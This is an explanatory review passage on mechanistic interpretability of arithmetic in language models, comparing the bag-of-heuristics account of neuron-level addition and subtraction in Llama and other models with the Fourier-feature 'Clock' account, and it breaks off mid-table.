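# Bag-of-heuristics findings on how language models compute

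## What it means to compute by a bag of heuristics

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It also learns arithmetic from this training. Given "47 + 38 =", a model such as Meta's Llama 3 usually continues with "85", although nobody programmed an addition routine into it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how the insides of trained networks produce their outputs, often use addition as a test case. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that adds using many loose rules, each of which raises the score of a whole range of possible answers. The right answer gets the highest score because more rules support it than any other answer. This is called a "bag of heuristics", and it differs both from a robust procedure like the one children learn at school and from memorising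 sums in the training text.

### Algorithm, lookup, heuristic

An algorithm here means an ordered procedure that is short relative to the cases it covers and gives the right answer for every input in its domain. To compute 47 + 38 by column addition, for example, you add the units (7 + 8 = 15), write 5 and carry 1, then add the tens and the carry (4 + 3 + 1 = 8) to get 85. The order matters because the tens step needs the carry, and the same few steps work whether the numbers have two digits or two hundred.

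Much of the later dispute depends on the condition about shortness, which is easy to overlook. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines an algorithm formally as a finite graph of operations and observes that the complete list of a neural network's weight matrices would fit this definition. Every network would then trivially be an algorithm, so Seiller adds a test of succinctness: a program of size *n* has a succinct algorithm only if it implements some description of size at most *f(n)*, where *f* grows more slowly than *n*. A standard counting argument shows that the share of programs passing this test falls to zero as *n* grows. Because a trained network is not a program drawn at random, the theorem cannot settle whether a particular model contains an algorithm, but it does mean that researchers have to find a compact description and cannot presume that one exists.

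Lookup, or memorisation, means storing each answer separately, with no rule that links them. A complete addition table for whole numbers with sums up to 1,000 has about half a million entries, and the entry for 47 + 38 doesn't help with 47 + 39.

A heuristic is a simple rule that points towards the right answer but fails on some inputs when used alone. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) study questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They call a comparison rule a heuristic if it disagrees with the correct rule on at least one pair of quantities. "Pick the bigger numeral" fails on this question, while "Pick the bigger unit" gets it right but fails on 300 cm against 1.2 m. A model can use both cues by taking a weighted sum of them and choosing the quantity the sum favours.

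Under this definition, a computation built from heuristics can be exact. When two quantities are compared, the logarithm of the ratio of their numerals is a heuristic, and so is the logarithm of the ratio of their units. The equally weighted sum of the two is never wrong, because it is the logarithm of the ratio of the quantities. Whether a network's computation is exact therefore depends on how finely it registers the cues and how it weighs them. The models that Sasaki and colleagues tested did not meet these conditions. In Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, the exact sum explained 2% of the variance in the model's preferences between metric lengths that differed by a factor of less than about 1.6. The signs of the two terms (which numeral is bigger, which unit is bigger) explained 76%. Sasaki and colleagues add that even an account of this kind that predicts well does not single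 out one mechanism inside the network.

### How loose rules give an exact answer

Suppose the prompt "47 + 38 =" activates three rules. The first adds one point to every candidate answer between 80 and 95, the second to every candidate that ends in 5, and the third to every candidate between 70 and 90.

| Candidate | Between 80 and 95 | Ends in 5 | Between 70 and 90 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
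| 75 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 84 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **85** | 1 | 1 | 1 | **3** |
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Only 85 satisfies all three rules, so it is the answer, although no single rule identifies it. This method differs from column addition because the rules have no order and none uses a partial result from another. It also differs from lookup because no rule is specific to this sum. The rule about final digits, for example, applies to a tenth of all additions.

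A rule can respond to "the result lies between 80 and 95" before the network has the result, because the rule needs only the rough sizes of the two numbers. Similarly, the rule about the final digit needs only the 7 and the 8.

The toy model's errors also depend on which rule is missing. Without the rule about final digits, every number from 80 to 90 ties at two points. Without the rule for 80 to 95, 75 and 85 tie, so the model may answer 75 instead of 85. A pupil who forgets to carry the 1 also writes 75, so a wrong answer alone is poor evidence of the method used.

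### The parts of a language model

Nearly all these models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the architecture in the form interpretability researchers use. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words, or numbers. Llama3-8B, the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it splits "47 + 38 =" into four tokens. Each token position has its own vector, called the residual stream, which starts as a learned vector for the token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it.

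Each layer has two parts, attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, which is the only way information about 47 or 38 reaches the "=" position, where the model has to produce its answer. The MLP then processes each position separately. It consists of thousands of neurons, each with an output vector and a set of input weights that detect a pattern. When the pattern is present, the neuron activates and adds its output vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of its activation.

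After the last layer, the model compares the final position's vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is a raw score per token, called a logit, and a further step converts the logits into probabilities. Every component writes to the stream by addition, and this last comparison is linear apart from a rescaling step, so the logit of a token *t* splits into separate contributions:

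$$\text{logit}(t) = x \cdot u_t + \sum_h h \cdot u_t + \sum_i a_i \,(v_i \cdot u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the stored vector for token *t*, $x$ is the starting vector at the final position, $h$ runs over the outputs of the attention heads at that position, and $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and output vector of neuron *i*. The scoring in the table above is therefore a simplified version of how the model computes logits. A neuron that activates when the sum lies between 80 and 95, and whose output vector aligns with the stored vectors for the tokens 80 to 95, slightly raises the logit of each of those tokens.

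### Five tools and their limits

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some quantity from a model's activations. Researchers record the residual stream at a given layer and position for many sums, then train the probe to predict the correct answer from that vector. If it succeeds on sums it has not seen, the answer is present there in an easily readable form. But the model might not use it, since the information could be a by-product. If the probe fails, the answer may still be present in a form the probe could not read.

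The logit lens needs no training. It treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it were the final one and converts it into scores over the vocabulary. Applied to a neuron's output vector, it lists the tokens whose scores the neuron directly raises or lowers, which is how a researcher can tell that a neuron raises the scores of answers between 80 and 95. It misses indirect effects. A neuron may write something that only a later layer can use, and its list of tokens will then look like noise. *PatchLens*, a 2026 paper that adapts these methods for non-experts, describes the logit lens as reading the internal state and activation patching as intervening on it.

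Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value it had on another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the steps. A researcher chooses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved value, checks whether the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats this for every component of interest. The method traces only what differs between the prompts. For example, swapping "47 + 38 =" for "47 + 31 =" finds the components that track the second number, but not those that handle the 47 or the plus sign.

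Patching activations from a prompt that produces the behaviour into one that does not tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching in the reverse direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results when either of two components could produce the behaviour alone, because disrupting one then changes nothing. A bag of overlapping rules contains many such near-redundancies, so a weak effect from patching a single neuron is weak evidence that the neuron does not contribute.

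Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many prompts. Zero is an arbitrary value and can push the network into states it never enters in normal use. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, regard the average as more principled because it removes only what varies between prompts. Researchers can knock out a set of components, or keep only that set and ablate the rest. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses both designs to test whether the same neurons serve symbolic sums, word problems and code. Damage after a knockout shows that a component matters but not what it computes. The damage can also understate the component's role. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

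Faithfulness puts a number on a whole circuit, meaning a subset of components that researchers claim carries out a task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the full model's performance remains. Nikankin and colleagues compute it as

$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

where *NL* is the logit of the correct answer divided by the largest logit, *c* is the model with only the circuit intact, *M* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If those three cases scored 0.9, 1.0 and 0.2, to take invented figures, faithfulness would be 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88.

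A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the test as well as on the circuit. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They also showed that seemingly minor choices, such as whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, can change the score a great deal. Even a high, stable score doesn't show how a circuit computes its answers. The full model would score perfectly, and a circuit that recovers 95% of its performance might use column addition or a thousand loose rules. Researchers can use faithfulness to find the relevant parts of the model, but they have to examine those parts to learn how they work.

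### The phrase and its three readings

The phrase "bag of heuristics" entered the field in 2024, in a report on a small network trained to predict legal moves in Othello. In October of that year, Nikankin and colleagues applied it to arithmetic in general-purpose models, citing the Othello work as concurrent with theirs. They placed what they found "somewhere in the middle" between an algorithm and memorisation.

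These findings can be read in three ways. The first is that the bag is a successful explanation. On this reading, the rules are how the model adds, researchers can list them and predict which sums the model will do worse on when they remove some, and the wish for a tidier explanation only reflects the researchers' preferences. The second is that the list is long because no shorter description exists, so a catalogue of several thousand neurons records what is in the network without helping anyone understand it much. The third is that each of these readings is true of different parts. Much of what individual neurons do in addition might follow from a few shared features, such as a number's position in a cycle of ten, which would provide a short description one level above the neurons. Whatever those features don't explain, or some other task, might still have no short description.

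## Neuron-by-neuron experiments on arithmetic

Researchers worked out where arithmetic happens in a language model before they could describe how it happens. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, patched four models of 2.8 to 7 billion parameters, one layer and one token position at a time. For pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers, they measured how far patching in one attention or MLP output from the first question moved the model towards that question's answer:

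$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)}+\frac{P(r')}{P^*(r')}\right)-1$$

Here $r$ is the answer to the question that supplied the activation, $r'$ is the answer to the question the model was processing, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the probabilities before and after the patch. Both fractions measure relative change, so a patch that raises an answer from 0.1% to 10% counts for far more than one that raises it from 40% to 80%.

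In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, attention in layers 11 to 18 moved information about the numbers to the last token position, where MLP layers around layer 20 turned it into information about the result. Stolfo and colleagues checked this last step with pairs of questions that share an answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Layers that carry the result, unlike those that carry the two numbers, should have no effect when the answers match. The later MLP layers at the last position accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLP layers (on a logarithmic scale) when the answers differed, and for 4.4% when they matched. They also contributed little when the model had to pick a number out of the prompt (8.7%) or recall a fact (4.2%).

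These experiments located the computation but left its method open. Nikankin and colleagues went on to examine the individual neurons.

### The circuit behind a four-token sum

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and two older open models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, none of them with extra training in arithmetic. Each prompt had four tokens: a number, one of the four basic operators, a second number and an equals sign. The numbers ran from 0 to 300, and the answer also had to be a single token. The paper used 100 prompts per operator to find the circuit and another 100 to test it, and kept only prompts that the model completed correctly.

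To find the circuit, they patched in activations from a random second prompt. For "226 - 68 =", this might be "21 + 17 =". MLP layers mattered more than attention heads, and very few heads mattered at all. Llama3-8B uses the same three heads for all four operators. One in layer 2 copies the operator to the last position, one in layer 15 copies the second number, and one in layer 16 copies the first. Blocking any earlier flow of information into the positions these heads copy from didn't change the circuit's performance, so each head seems to carry information only about the token it copies. The model therefore brings the two numbers together only at the equals sign, about halfway through the network.

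A single circuit containing all the MLP layers and every attention head that any operator needs had an average faithfulness score of 0.96. Nikankin and colleagues also looked for the smallest adequate set of heads for each operator. Addition, subtraction and division each needed six heads, with scores of 0.96 to 0.98. Multiplication needed 20 heads and reached only 0.90.

Next they trained linear probes to read the correct answer from the residual stream at every layer and position. In Llama3-8B the probes succeeded only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards. The circuit consists almost entirely of MLP layers from there on, so those layers must be writing the answer.

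Nikankin and colleagues then patched the neurons in those layers one by one and found that few had a large effect. When they kept the 200 most important neurons in each layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, and replaced the rest with their average activations, faithfulness stayed high. Over 16 layers, that is 3,200 neurons per operator. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator are unique to it, so they analysed the four operators' circuits separately from then on.

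*Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) also finds that few neurons matter for arithmetic. Masking the 99 most important neurons cut accuracy on one-digit division by 84.6%, and masking only the top ten cut it by 51.3%.

### Following 226 − 68 through the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues describe each neuron as a key and a value, an idea they took from earlier work on how models process text. The key is the neuron's input weights, and the value is its output vector. In the Llama 3 models a neuron has two sets of input weights, $g$ and $k$, and its activation on a stream vector $x$ is a product:

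$$a = \sigma(g \cdot x)\,(k \cdot x)$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that is close to zero for negative inputs and grows with positive ones.

The researchers ran the model on every pair of numbers and plotted each neuron's activation as a heat map, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other. A neuron that depends on only one of the numbers produces horizontal or vertical bands. A neuron that depends on the result of a subtraction produces a diagonal stripe, because pairs with the same difference, such as 226 − 68, 227 − 69 and 228 − 70, lie on the same diagonal. The researchers then applied the logit lens to each neuron's output vector to find which number tokens it promotes most.

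The correct answer to "226 - 68 =" is 158. The first MLP layer starts the computation by processing each number separately. Neuron 7101 in this layer fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, and neuron 8969 fires for numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Nikankin and colleagues compare this layer to a second stage of embedding, because it adds numerical properties to each token's vector. The attention heads then copy these enriched vectors to the last position, where the five subtraction-circuit neurons in the following table operate.

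| Neuron | Fires when | Tokens it raises most | Does 226 − 68 = 158 fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16, no. 360 | The second number appears to end in 8 | 369, 271, 761, 762, 522 | Yes |
| Layer 16, no. 747 | The result is below 100 and ends in 5 | 15, 5, 015, 535, 764 | No |
| Layer 24, no. 12439 | The result lies between 150 and 180 | Numbers between 150 and 180 | Yes |
| Layer 29, no. 1647 | The result is a multiple of 8 | 192, 384, 288, 576, 336 | No |
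| Layer 30, no. 8806 | The two numbers are equal | 0, 000, 006, 002, 004 | No |

Nikankin and colleagues call neuron 12439 a direct heuristic. Its firing depends on both numbers in the problem, and its output vector raises the scores of the tokens that would be correct answers when it fires. It raises the score of 158 relative to 258 but does not separate 158 from 157, so other neurons have to do that.

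Neuron 360 is an indirect heuristic. It responds to only one number, and the tokens it raises have no visible connection with 158 or with each other. Later layers seem to use its output, and might combine "the second number ends in 8" with "the first number ends in 6" to conclude that the answer ends in 8. An indirect neuron can thus affect the answer only through other neurons, which gives the bag of heuristics more internal order than a simple vote in which every rule independently adds points to candidate answers.

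### How a neuron gets its label

Nikankin and colleagues looked through many heat maps by eye and grouped the recurring shapes into five families of rules. The first three can apply to either number or to the result.

| Family | Rule | Versions tested | A real example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The value lies in an interval | Widths of 10, 30, 50 and 100 (2, 10 and 100 for division) | Result between 150 and 180 |
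| Remainder | The value leaves a given remainder when divided by *n* | *n* from 2 to 9, and 11, 13 and 15 | A multiplication neuron whose ten favourite tokens are all multiples of 13 |
| Digit pattern | Some of the value's three digits match a template | Any template, with leading zeros | An addition neuron for results with 6 as the tens digit |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal | One | The subtraction neuron that promotes 0 |
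| Several results | The answer belongs to a small set of unrelated numbers | Sets of two to four, for division only | Quotients of 1, 2, 7 or 8 |

An automatic procedure then compared every important neuron with every rule:

1. Run the model on all pairs of numbers for one operator and record the neuron's activation at the last position, which gives a grid with one cell per prompt.
2. If the rule is a direct one, multiply each cell by the score that the neuron's output vector gives to that prompt's correct answer. The grid then shows how much the neuron helps the right answer on each prompt. For an indirect rule, leave the grid as it is.
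3. List the prompts that satisfy the rule and count them. Call this number *k*.
4. List the *k* prompts with the highest values in the grid.
5. Calculate the share of prompts that appear on both lists. If it is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

With operands up to 300 and no negative results, there are 45,451 subtraction prompts, and 4,216 of them have a result from 150 to 180. A neuron gets the label "result between 150 and 180" if at least 2,530 of the 4,216 prompts that activate it most strongly have results in that range, which is a score of 0.6. A neuron that fired at random would score about 0.09, so a score of 0.6 is good evidence that the neuron has something to do with that range.

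The procedure gave labels to 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator. Nikankin and colleagues inspected the rest by hand and found no clear pattern. Many neurons received several labels because the procedure tests each rule separately.

### Knocking out neurons

A neuron's label describes when it fires, but this doesn't prove that the model uses the neuron that way. Nikankin and colleagues ran two knockout experiments to test whether it does.

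In the first experiment, the researchers took one rule at a time, set all neurons labeled with that rule to zero, and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the rule and 100 that did not. If the rule is "the first number is even", for example, 226 − 68 fits and 227 − 68 does not. For most rules, accuracy fell more on the prompts that fit. On those prompts, it fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

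Even with a rule removed entirely, the model still solved about two thirds of the sums that the rule covers. Nikankin and colleagues offer two reasons. Some neurons have poor recall, meaning that they don't activate on many of the prompts their label covers, so removing them has no effect on those prompts. Each prompt also has support from several unrelated rules. If the 150–180 neurons are removed, neurons that track last digits or remainders still raise the score of 158, which may be enough to keep it ahead of other answers. The second reason is what one should expect from a bag of heuristics, but the first fits the account less well, because a neuron with poor recall does not quite implement the rule in its label.

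In the second experiment, the researchers took each correctly solved prompt, listed the rules that its numbers and correct answer satisfy, and removed the neurons that best matched those rules. As a control, they removed the same number of neurons associated with rules that the prompt does not satisfy. In all four models, accuracy fell much further when they removed the matching neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing 25 randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it far less.

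This second result is stronger because it means that someone who knows only the labels can pick out the neurons that a particular sum depends on. The large damage is expected, however. The direct labels already take into account how much a neuron raises the correct answer, so the researchers removed neurons they had chosen partly for their support of that answer. The knockout confirms that the labels predict which neurons matter for which sums, but it is weaker evidence that the rules in the labels correctly describe what those neurons do.

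### The same sums in words and code

Llama-3-8B solves 75% of a set of 2,520 multiplications when they are written as symbols, 97% when they are written as Python code and 65% when they are written as word problems. A model that had learned a rule for arithmetic should be able to apply it in any of these formats. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, by Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), examines whether the three formats use different neurons or the same neurons in different states.

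The experiments used Llama-3-8B and two smaller related models with three billion and one billion parameters. For each operator and format, the researchers collected 200 prompts that the model solved, and used half to rank the neurons and half for testing. A fast gradient-based estimate narrowed each layer to 2,000 candidates, and exact patching then picked the top 200. The proportion of neurons shared across the three formats was highest among the top 50 to 100 per layer, and fell as the lists were extended. A small set of neurons thus seems to serve every format, while lower-ranked neurons are more format-specific. In Llama-3-8B the shared set has between 733 and 803 neurons, depending on the operator.

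Keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers, with attention and all earlier layers intact, preserved nearly all performance on addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division needed larger sets of neurons. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing random sets of the same size had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues found arithmetic problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another. They copied the activations of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one, only at the last position. When the successful run was in code or words and the failed run was in symbols, copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. For division, activations from word problems corrected about 90% of the failures, but activations from code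 gave erratic results that got worse as they copied more neurons. Copying random neurons corrected almost nothing.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that failures in one format come from the wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from a separate circuit. That seems right for the last stage of the computation, since the high repair rate is strong evidence that the formats share that stage. The repair rate is weaker evidence about where the failed run went wrong. For example, when the prompt was in symbols, the model might already have represented the numbers less well by layer 16. Copying activations from the successful run could hide such a problem, because that run had solved the same sum and many of the shared neurons write parts of the answer into the residual stream, so much of the answer is copied too.

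They also ran the classification procedure on the shared neurons separately for each format. A neuron that implements a rule should get the same labels in every format. On average, only 30.6% of the labelled neurons in Llama-3-8B received exactly the same set of rule families in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operators.

Exact agreement is a strict standard for neurons with several labels, since one rule's score dropping from 0.61 to 0.59 in one format is enough to break it. The observed agreement was still well above the 1% to 5% that the researchers found when they shuffled the labels. The average overlap between a neuron's families in any two formats, a less strict measure, was 0.75 out of 1. The neurons clearly do similar things in each format, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each neuron has one fixed rule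 that a label captures. In addition, 190 of the 784 shared addition neurons and 344 of the 768 shared division neurons had no label at all.

### Objections to the neuron evidence

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the rule types, so the procedure can only find rules that someone has already thought of, and a different list might divide up the same neurons differently. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, grouped neurons by digit position instead. They looked for neurons whose activation distinguishes the sub-sums at one position, such as 7 + 1 in the units column, and sorted them into separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. Then they swapped the activations of one circuit between two sums. For example, 347 + 231 gives 578, and 261 + 512 gives 773. Copying the units circuit's activations from the second sum into the first should produce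 573, which has the units digit of 773 and the other digits of 578.

In Llama3-8B, this swap produced the predicted hybrid answer in 51% of additions for the units circuit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. This test used only sums without carries. When the researchers introduced a carry, the next digit mostly stayed the same, so the mechanism for carries seems to lie elsewhere.

Baeumel and colleagues also looked at the neurons that distinguished most sharply between digits, and many showed the patterns that Nikankin and colleagues had described. A neuron for results between 900 and 999, meaning those with a hundreds digit of 9, belonged to the hundreds circuit, and a neuron for even results belonged to the units circuit. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of a digit-by-digit method.

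This reinterpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than for the rules. The analysis of individual neurons was small and qualitative. The digit circuits also cover about 60% of the MLP neurons per layer in Llama3-8B addition, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found 1.5% sufficient. Swapping that many neurons is a coarse test of what particular ones do. Still, it shows that the names of the families are partly a matter of convention.

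Each model's circuit comes from arithmetic problems that the model gets right. This matters little for Llama3-8B, which solves 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions. It matters a lot for the two older models, because Pythia-6.9B solves only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions, and GPT-J solves 23% and 9%. Their circuits therefore describe how they handle a small and possibly unusual set of prompts. They score better in division partly because half of the permitted division prompts have 0 as their answer. The claim that all four models use a bag of heuristics is therefore well supported for the two Llama models and only loosely supported for the others. The Llama results resemble each other most, and the knockouts had a clearer effect in Llama3-70B than in the two older models.

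*Multi-digit tokens may force the model to use heuristics.* A model that receives 226 as one token cannot add or subtract digit by digit unless it first extracts the digits from that token's vector, so the bag of heuristics might be a side effect of how the Llama models split numbers into tokens. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model with single-digit tokens might behave differently.

Baeumel and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, which reads and writes numbers one digit at a time. When it was about to write the first digit of a three-digit answer, 70–90% of the neurons per layer were sensitive to the hundreds column. Neurons sensitive to the tens column were common in a few layers and then became rare, and none were sensitive to the units column. The model therefore computes the digit it needs next and perhaps checks the following column for a carry, whereas Llama must have all the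 digits ready at once.

Models with single-digit tokens are not clearly closer to the schoolbook algorithm, though. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) finds that all the models it tests, whatever their tokenization, rely on looking one digit ahead when they add several numbers. A rule like this can fail even with two numbers. In 348 + 251 = 599 and 349 + 251 = 600, the first digit of the answer depends on the units column, because the tens digits add up to 9 and produce a carry only if the units do. The Llama results may not hold in detail for single-digit models, but single-digit tokens do not seem to remove the reliance on shortcuts.

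Nikankin and colleagues had no correct labels to compare theirs with, so they set the 0.6 threshold by estimating false matches by hand. The threshold is easier to reach for some rules than for others. A random neuron would score 0.09 for "result between 150 and 180" but about 0.56 for "result between 0 and 100", because 25,351 of the 45,451 subtraction prompts have a result in that range. A neuron with only a slight preference for small results would therefore pass. Both kinds of label count equally toward the 91% figure.

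The 2026 replication points to the same problem in multiplication, where most permitted prompts involve small numbers. All 733 shared multiplication neurons in Llama-3-8B received a label. The overlap between their rule families in different formats was 0.76, but it was still 0.57 with shuffled labels. Much of the agreement therefore comes from labels that are common enough to match by chance.

Labels can also be too broad for the neuron they describe. The top ten tokens for one addition neuron in layer 31 of Llama3-8B are the numbers from 250 to 259. Its labels are "result between 240 and 270", "result between 250 and 300" and "tens digit 5". Each is roughly true, but someone who had only the labels would have to combine them to guess the neuron's top tokens.

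The narrower findings still hold. A small share of the neurons in the later layers produces most of those layers' contribution to the answer, many of these neurons respond to recognisable properties of the numbers, and removing them damages performance on the sums that their labels predict. The loose match between labels and neurons matters more for anyone who wants to treat the list of labels as a program that could replace the neurons.

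### What a result label leaves out

Neuron 12439 is labeled "result between 150 and 180". A neuron like this already tracks the result of the subtraction, and the label does not explain how.

A neuron could respond to differences between 150 and 180 in at least two ways. First, it could estimate the difference itself from the rough sizes of 226 and 68. A single Llama neuron can in principle do this because its activation is the product of two readings of the residual stream. If the stream contains the size of each number, the first reading could be close to zero unless the difference is above 150, and the second could be positive only when the difference is below 180. Their product would then be positive only between 150 and 180.

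Alternatively, the neuron could respond to a result that earlier neurons have already computed. It sits in layer 24, and the probes that Naganna and colleagues trained on Llama-3-8B could recover the correct answer more than half the time from layer 19 onwards, and 92% of the time at layer 29. By layer 24, then, the stream often contains something close to 158, and detecting that 158 lies between 150 and 180 takes no subtraction. The heat map would show the same diagonal stripe in both cases, and the neuron would get the same label.

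Naganna and colleagues labeled the shared addition neurons in Llama-3-8B on prompts written in symbols. About four in five of the labels describe the result, and the rest describe the numbers being added. Most of the bag is therefore open to the question of whether a neuron helps compute the sum or only responds to it once it is computed.

Some evidence suggests that a smaller group of neurons does the adding first. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) traced sums in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, which work on features that repeat periodically as numbers increase. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) separately ranked neurons using gradients, with no prior theory of how the model adds, and 17 of those 28 were among its top 40 for addition. If subtraction in Llama3-8B works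 similarly, "result between 150 and 180" accurately describes neuron 12439, but the subtraction itself took place several layers earlier.

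## Evidence that numbers are added on circles

The 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B belong to a rival account of how language models add, in which a model stores each number as a set of positions on circles and adds two numbers by adding their angles, much like turning the hand of a clock. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that three language models learned this method from ordinary text. Nikankin and colleagues had reported a bag of heuristics in two of them, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The third, Llama-3.1-8B, is a close relative of the Llama-3-8B they studied, so the two accounts cover nearly the same models and sums.

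### Numbers as positions on circles

A Fourier feature is a direction in a model's activations that varies periodically with a number. Such features come in pairs. For a number $n$ and a period $T$, the pair

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

gives the position of $n$ on a circle that takes $T$ steps to go round. On the period-10 circle each step is 36°, so 8, 18 and 68 all sit at 288°, and the position records a number's final digit and nothing else. The period-2 circle separates even numbers from odd ones. On the period-100 circle every number from 0 to 99 has its own position, but neighbours are only 3.6° apart.

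Work on these features in language models started with *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu, Sharan and Jia, 2024). According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, Zhou and colleagues analysed a copy of the small model GPT-2 that had received extra training, and found that the periodic components of its number representations were critical for addition. They also had preliminary results suggesting that larger models without the extra training use similar features. To find periodic components, they lined up a model's stored vectors for consecutive numbers and applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the vectors vary at each period. In many models the result has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

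Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same spikes in GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer. They also looked for the single direction along which the vectors for 0 to 99 differ most, and found that position along it grows roughly in proportion to the number. They combined the two findings in one formula for the vector $h_a$ that represents a number $a$:

$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top},\qquad B(a)=\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

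The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and $C$ is a matrix of fitted coefficients that maps each entry of $B(a)$ to a direction in the residual stream. With one circle and one linear term, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix. Here four circles share one linear term, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the shape a generalized helix, or number helix. $B(a)$ has nine entries, but the sine for period 2 is zero at every whole number, so it contributes nothing.

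Choosing the periods took some judgement. The period-2 spike appears when the analysis covers 360 consecutive numbers but not when it covers 361. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose period 100 partly because its component was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10. They also restricted the analysis to numbers below 100, because GPT-J's representations jump at 100 and three-digit numbers seem to occupy a different region.

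### The Clock algorithm

Write $\theta_a = 2\pi a/T$ for the angle of $a$ on a circle of period $T$. The angle of $a+b$ is then $\theta_a+\theta_b$, and the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry give its position:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b+\cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

A network that holds the positions of both numbers on the circle can therefore find the position of their sum with four multiplications, one subtraction and one addition, without computing any angles. Researchers first described this method in small networks trained on modular addition, and it became known as the Clock algorithm.

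For example, 18 + 4 can be computed on the period-10 circle, where each step is 36°. The number 18 sits at 288° (cosine 0.309, sine −0.951) and 4 sits at 144° (cosine −0.809, sine 0.588). The angle-addition identities give the sum a cosine of 0.309 and a sine of 0.951, which is the position at 72°. Adding the angles directly gives 432°, a full turn more than 72°. Since 72° is two steps, the sum ends in 2. On the period-100 circle, where each step is 3.6°, 18 sits at 64.8° and 4 at 14.4°. Their angles add to 79.2°, which is the position of 22.

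Neither circle needs a separate step for carrying. When the last digits add up to ten or more, the extra ten disappears on the period-10 circle because the position wraps around. It is kept on the period-100 circle, where position depends on the whole number.

The period-100 circle gives 22 unaided, so it is not obvious why a model would need the others. The reason is precision. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains it for a small network whose correct answer is 13: on a single circle 12 and 14 also get high scores, and the network fixes this by doing the same addition on several circles at once. To see how this works for 22, suppose a model scores each candidate answer $c$ by how closely its position matches the computed position, and adds up the matches over all circles with equal weight:

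$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_T \cos\frac{2\pi(a+b-c)}{T}$$

By the same identities, each cosine equals $\cos\theta_{a+b}\cos\theta_c+\sin\theta_{a+b}\sin\theta_c$. That is a comparison of two vectors, which is how a transformer scores its candidate tokens.

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **22** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
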